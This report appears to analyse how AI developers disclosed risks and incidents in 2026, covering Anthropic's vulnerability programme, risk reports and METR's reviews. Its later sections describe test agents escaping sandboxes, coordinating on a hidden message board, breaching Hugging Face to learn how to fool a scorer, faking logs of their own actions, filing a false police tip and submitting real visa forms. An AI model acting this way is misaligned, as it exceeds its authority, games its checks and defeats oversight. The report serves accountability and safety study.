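Anthropic published an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May, well within its 90 days. It said that the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the difference. The partners' agreements at first limited what they could share, but Tech Brew reported that Anthropic later loosened those terms.

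Patches arrived slowly. The dashboard that Anthropic launched with the update initially listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026), so the patched share had risen only from 6% to 12%. Part of the reason is that many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The low share reflects their limited capacity more than any doubt about whether the flaws were real. Still, an exploitable flaw remains open to attackers until someone fixes it, and Anthropic's model was finding flaws far faster than people could fix them.

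The security company VulnCheck audited Anthropic's public record as it was published. In June it found 27 fixed flaws on the dashboard, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. After an August update, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws but the detailed ledger beneath it listed only 202. Anthropic lists a flaw's details only after its waiting period ends, which may explain some of the gap. Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. He recounted that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used software curl, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

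The success rate depended on the question and on who answered it.

| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, April | Anthropic's contractors | 198 reports | Same severity as the model in 89% |
| Anthropic, May | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% real, but only 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
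| Garrity, August ledger | Software maintainers | Flaws that both they and Claude had rated | 51.3% high or critical, against 91.5% in Claude's ratings |
| Anthropic, November | Outside security firms | 6,376 flaws of all severities | 94.2% real |

Nearly all the flaws that specialists reviewed were real, which strongly supports the basic claim. Reviewers confirmed the severity ratings much less often, and the software's maintainers, who knew it best, agreed with them least often. Maintainers rate only some of the flaws they receive, so their figure may not apply to the rest. Applying the May rate to the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model reported as serious gives just under 3,900, which still supports the claim of "thousands" but is well below the model's own count.

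Even the 94.2% is generous, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also covers other Claude models, so it doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed. In November, however, Anthropic cut three of its totals after finding many duplicates among the reported flaws, and it published the correction. It also warned that the commitment dates in the ledger came from its own records and might be earlier than the date the hash was published. Only an outsider who had saved an earlier copy of the page could prove the timing independently.

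The prediction about rival models soon came true. The Institute found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far outperformed earlier trend lines in its narrow set of hacking tests, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*. These results made the danger more believable, but they also meant that Mythos was less unusual and that Anthropic could achieve less by withholding it, much as copying had limited OpenAI in 2019. Even a few weeks' head start is still useful to a company with flaws to fix.

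Anthropic itself soon widened access, opening the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 22 May it had said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Three weeks later, customers including a legal technology firm were already using Claude Fable 5, one of the model's successors. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it never released a final version of the original model to the public, which would have let anyone test the April claims.

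### Who acted, and on what information

Companies and governments took many steps after 7 April, but mostly because they had access to the model or had heard about a later event.

The partners' patches depended on access to the model. Mozilla and Cloudflare could have found the same bugs if Anthropic had given it to them quietly. The same is true of the banks in the programme, one of which used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. If publication had an effect, it was most likely on organisations without access. Anthropic said in May that the project had spurred many of them to scan their own code with public models, but did not name any or say how many. The UK's AI Security Institute also used its results to urge organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep proper logs, which would have been sensible advice even without Mythos.

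The fall in share prices is easy to link to the leaked draft because it followed the leak immediately. Investors traded on the draft before Anthropic published its evidence.

The US government's most forceful response had a different trigger. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Citing press reports, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to a US company's warning to officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals at short notice, so it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

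The April documents may have made officials quicker to believe the warning, because they already knew what Anthropic thought such a model could do. But the company had also been briefing them privately, so they might have known this anyway. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme for developers and government to cooperate on new models. Its timing suggests a connection to Mythos but is not enough to establish one.

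On 26 June the department exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026). In April Anthropic had chosen who could use its model, but by late June it needed the government's permission for its list. Also on 26 June, Mayer Brown notes, another developer launched its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Official pressure explains this spread of restricted release better than Anthropic's example does. Other developers could also have concluded that a company which advertises a dangerous model may lose control of who can buy it.

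OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra was almost the reverse of Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves as well as what it can do, and the public first learned of this from the press. The decision is hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt, because poor alignment results do not attract buyers and OpenAI did not announce the news itself. Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that OpenAI was worried. But they had little means of judging whether the worry was justified, because the news report offered nothing like the patched flaws and hashes that Anthropic had published in April.

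## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Outsiders can learn something about a company's private evidence from a reviewer who has seen it. Anthropic took up this idea in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish regular risk reports, and Anthropic says it will work towards having outside experts review them. The new version also drops Anthropic's pledge to stop if it could not make a model safe enough.

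### A promise to stop becomes a promise to report

The original 2023 policy made if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development and release until it did. The protections for Claude Opus 4 came from this scheme. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the Opus 4 protections, but, as GovAI pointed out, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

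Anthropic said its thresholds were blurrier in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time a slower laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later thresholds called for. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

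GovAI reports another justification for the new policy. Under the old one, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Removing that penalty makes an honest declaration easier but also weakens its effect. GovAI thought that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable but defending the release anyway would not provoke the same reaction.

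Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version a plan of action and said it contained no real commitments. He objected most to the lack of any checkpoint that a model must pass before release. He also noted that a company that judges its own safety argument can always convince itself if the matter is important enough.

Disclosure replaced a promise to pause that was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. GovAI had always thought a pause unlikely, but it faulted Anthropic for letting people think the promise was binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later defended the change as necessary flexibility in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduced. Whether readers gained much from the change depends on whether anyone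 can check the reports.

Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Its public version must also be so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions go that far. The company said in February that its models did not yet require a review, but it had already started trial runs.

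### A survey of 16 people

METR carried out those trials. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, dealt with the risk that a model could take over scientific research and produce dangerous advances faster than anyone could respond.

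Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even its entry-level researchers, and that the risk was therefore very low. Most of the company's tests of independent work had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

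The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%, so the answers could not support a claim of "very low" risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting respondents enter their own figure.

The wording also favoured reassuring answers. In one table, Anthropic asked staff about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic messaged them to ask for clarification, but it did not question the people whose answers implied less risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these exchanges, though it saw only summaries. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can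 judge such effects on their own work.

After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. One missing answer out of sixteen hardly changes the risk assessment, but readers of the public report could not have found the mistake.

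METR also thought that a perfect survey would not have been enough. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant problems | Agreed |
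| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from this model automating research is very low | Significant problems | Agreed |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agreed |

METR agreed with the main conclusion because of evidence that didn't come from Anthropic. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

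Readers can see from the split verdict which evidence to trust and when the reassurance no longer applies. A simple pass would have hidden that the survey could barely have detected the danger, while a fail would have suggested that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Months of uneventful public use can reassure people about Opus 4.6, but an unreleased model has no such record, so a reviewer of an equally weak report on one would have much less other evidence to rely on.

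METR issued two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other assumed that Anthropic would reword the passage about the survey to acknowledge the missing answer. The second version dropped the complaint about the missing answer and a minor one, but kept the criticisms of the survey's design. The correction METR expected was therefore small and did not change Anthropic's conclusion. The August report included a more direct measure, a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. METR had asked for evidence beyond surveys, but Anthropic may have planned the test anyway.

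The review was also slow. METR began it on 6 March and published it in May. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that neither the report nor the review covered.

### The August report and two further reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model causing harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that from May 2025 to April 2026 it had run about 133 million contractor chats without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web considered this lapse more serious than the raised estimate.

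The misalignment section breaks the risk into a simple product:

risk = chance that a fault exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic applied this to known faults, unknown faults that would appear in almost every situation, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular situations. It concluded that the total risk was very low, but rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty.

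Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledged that several later claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thought it was probably true for now, but pointed out that a test may miss abilities that a model is good at concealing. He also doubted Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The company had not noticed the hacking incidents it disclosed in July until it searched its records.

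The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to order an outside review, and Mowshowitz wrote that if he were the Trust, he would at least order one next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, under arrangements with Anthropic.

The first of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was deliberately light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, the reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

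The second review drew on far more evidence. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also said the public report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

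Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The February rules require outside review if a model has crossed that threshold and its report is heavily redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it also largely decides when it must submit to review.

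Readers could not check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is stronger than the first, since faster development elsewhere is part of the danger METR was assessing. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

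### What an outsider can do without access

Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card with OpenAI's, Google's and four earlier ones from Anthropic, which it could do without anyone's permission. Most people could not test the models at the time because Anthropic had switched them off in response to the US export order.

Simula found that some headline scores were unrepeatable because they depended on Anthropic's private testing software and methods, on large computing budgets, or on settings that ordinary customers could not use. It also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions in a test and its score is therefore too high.

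Anthropic had nevertheless become less open on the second point, no longer giving certain details about contaminated training data. Simula also criticised a background safeguard that weakened the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. It found that the models had become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input and at handling the risk of self-harm, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines.

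Simula could spot a missing detail or an overly optimistic headline, but it could not have found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey. METR could find that error because it had the company's records. However, readers have to trust METR's findings, whereas anyone can repeat Simula's comparison using the published cards.

### What makes a reviewer independent

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued against putting much trust in METR as a check on the company. Gyges quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's policy sets a similar standard for its compulsory reviews, under which the people who do the work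 may not have a financial interest in the company, or relatives, partners or housemates there.

Money is a smaller problem. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL. METR uses some of this for its own research, so it could still lose something valuable in a dispute with a developer.

METR has since written that Anthropic's public report understated the pace of development, which a reviewer anxious to please the company would probably not have done. This counts against the suspicion that METR protects Anthropic, but it does not answer Gyges's other objections, including that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

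Anthropic had the same control over METR's text in May and October, and less in November.

| Published | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| October | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November | A private report, internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

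A veto is the more dangerous power because a company could use it to suppress an unwelcome conclusion entirely. In the spring, METR could tell people that a review was under way, so they would eventually have noticed if it never appeared. By November, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it could show readers much less of the evidence behind them. More access tends to have this effect because the reviewer sees more secrets that the company will want to cut.

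METR's reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research but leave out the section on biological and chemical weapons, which describes the lapse in the filters. METR had said in its May review that it lacked expertise in that area. Readers who hear that METR reviewed the risk report could easily assume that it reviewed the whole report.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it does not depend on developers for money, but it does need them to provide access to their models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the Institute, although it gave comparable American bodies access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from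 the Institute before launch.

Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. In August the Institute had caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its tests. There is no evidence that these findings influenced Anthropic, but an institute that depends on voluntary access has to consider whether a critical finding might lead a developer to withhold its next model.

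Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the Institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relied on voluntary cooperation had "no teeth", and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. The British government pointed out that the Institute was still working with Anthropic and had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Next Web said it was too early to tell whether this was a single decision or a new policy.

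OpenAI therefore did better than Anthropic on this occasion. METR (2026) had also tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release, and later held an inquiry at the company after a security breach. Google was slower to give access, and in 2025 the Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public had it. But when GovAI examined Anthropic's new policy in early 2026, it found no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Without such a report, an outside tester can still measure a model but has no written argument from the company to criticise.

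METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its joint assessment of these three companies and Meta, avoided some of these problems. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which of their confidential evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

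In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer go further and give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could then check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did, and by mid-October Anthropic had given such access to six METR researchers. This could solve the timing problem, because the researchers would no longer have to wait for a report before starting work.

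Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he welcomed the access but called six people a pilot. Anthropic could add more evaluators fairly easily, but the examiners' legal authority would be harder to copy. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Gyges argued that Anthropic can end METR's role whenever it likes.

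## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

METR's researchers got employee-level access to Anthropic after a summer of accidents, most of which outsiders had heard about late. The most serious was in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose models had done it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, but some of its staff had seen signs of trouble in May.

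### Six weeks of warnings

Most of what outsiders know about the period before the breach comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May an agent left a note in some shared software, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the software became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet from runs that were supposed to have no access to it. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the internet access.

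On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic caused an outage, and on 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software. OpenAI took the software offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

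By this point two groups of staff had seen the message board, yet OpenAI reports that the leaders of the July response did not know about it or understand its significance. The company had some working alarms but no way to get one team's observations to the people who could have stopped the tests.

Agents had internet access again by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

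### Who told the public

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The disclosure described an attack run from start to finish by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model they used. It had reported the attack to the police. Usefully for other defenders, the company also said that the safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it had switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

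The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

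A day is fast, but OpenAI may have had little choice. Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so Hugging Face might soon have traced the breach to OpenAI without help. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody else had noticed an incident.

That first statement (OpenAI, 2026) was inaccurate or incomplete in places. OpenAI described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", but explained on 28 July that it was a research prototype never meant for release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is publicly available. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July alert, but OpenAI did not mention any activity in May. Its staff said at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the activity went back to that month.

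By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were publicly pressing OpenAI for more details, and its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions at a press event, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face released a 23-page post-mortem at the end of July. OpenAI's 37-page report came four weeks later. It was less technical than Hugging Face's, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

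The report was nonetheless damaging to OpenAI. It disclosed that staff had looked at the activity on 27 June and let the run continue, a detail OpenAI could have omitted. A companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), conceded that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and called the incident a warning shot. Readers can give these admissions considerable weight, because a company concerned only with its image would have had good reason to leave them out.

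### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It covered activity from 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later.

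The window excluded the sighting in May. It included the alert on 27 June, but the investigators had agreed not to assess how OpenAI handled it. The web edition from Redwood Research lists other subjects as out of scope: whether the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, how well OpenAI investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

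Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. He still considered it an open question what the company knew and when. OpenAI's report answers part of that question, but there is nobody outside the company to confirm the answer.

The investigators also did not check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when tested with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Both claims may be true, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

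The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except the general terms of the inquiry, and it allowed only thirty verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked a removal.

They disclosed two further weaknesses. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They said this had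 affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

### What the investigators established anyway

The investigators got better evidence by objecting to what OpenAI first gave them. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected itself. After the investigators used two drafts to point out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied many more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so readers don't have to rely only on OpenAI's word that the sample was representative.

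About 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

The investigators' most important finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the investigators found that agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents had also read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded that its scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not help them cheat.

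Developers should therefore worry about the motive, which better protection for the answers would not have removed. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some successfully faked commands. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but investigators of future incidents will depend on records of this kind.

The inquiry also helps explain why the agents persisted. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, while a few refused.

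### The disclosures that followed

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason Anthropic started searching its own test records on 23 July. This is unusually direct evidence that publication can change another company's conduct. Within a day, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations; the first break-in was in April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed, so they might never have found out without the search.

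Anthropic published its first account quickly and later had to correct it. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and often repeated this in its written reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Staff had replayed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

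The first search had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Casar had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Staff found the missed transcripts in August, before METR's outside review began, while gathering material for it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI did. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

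More cases emerged over the following weeks. Meta reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of behaviour it called "unexpected or concerning" (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

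OpenAI waited much longer to tell the Australian government. In June an experimental model, meant only for use inside the company, got into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved internal files and credentials, and agents obtained data from three other government bodies. OpenAI found no evidence that the model or agents had accessed anyone's medical records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in mid-August but did not notify the authorities until September, when it wrote to a general email address. OpenAI had not yet told Australia when it published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August.

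Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public on 23 September and said officials had learned of them almost three months after they occurred. OpenAI apologised six days later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

Anthropic's October disclosures were odder and less serious. Claude Haiku 4.5, while inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. A filter marked the tip as spam. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but not to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy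 failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | When the public heard, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, Hugging Face; 21 July, OpenAI |
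| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July, Anthropic |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August or later | Before publication | After 31 August, Anthropic |
| Australian sites (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | September | 23 September, the prime minister |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, Anthropic and the police |
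| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October, Anthropic |

The delays had different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the police tip and nine more to report it. The police called this "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A law requiring notice within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened that delay by less than a week. It would have given Australia notice at least two weeks earlier, because OpenAI had the facts and did not pass them on. Governments that want earlier warning need to address monitoring as well as notification, since a developer can meet a notice deadline and still take months to look at its logs.

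The UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic did not cover this incident in the assessment of its four break-ins but said it planned to examine the related transcripts.

METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It wants them to be able to run the models and examine the training data, neither of which it could do at OpenAI.

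### What companies and governments did

OpenAI's response was the most immediate. The company shut down the research prototype in July, paused one kind of training on models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind in late August. It also made a rule that addresses the mistake of 27 June. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI lost time and money by taking these steps, but no law required them and the company can reverse them. It would also have had reason to take them if the breach had stayed secret.

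Legal proceedings have more force, because they could end in an order that OpenAI has to obey. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into the breach, and there is also a federal trade inquiry. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI, which says the case is "completely without merit". An investigation or a lawsuit is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. California's transparency law did not require a report, because state officials judged the breach to be below its threshold.

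Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. Mission Local noted in its account of the breach that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. In September President Trump had technology executives sign an agreement to police themselves. He called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

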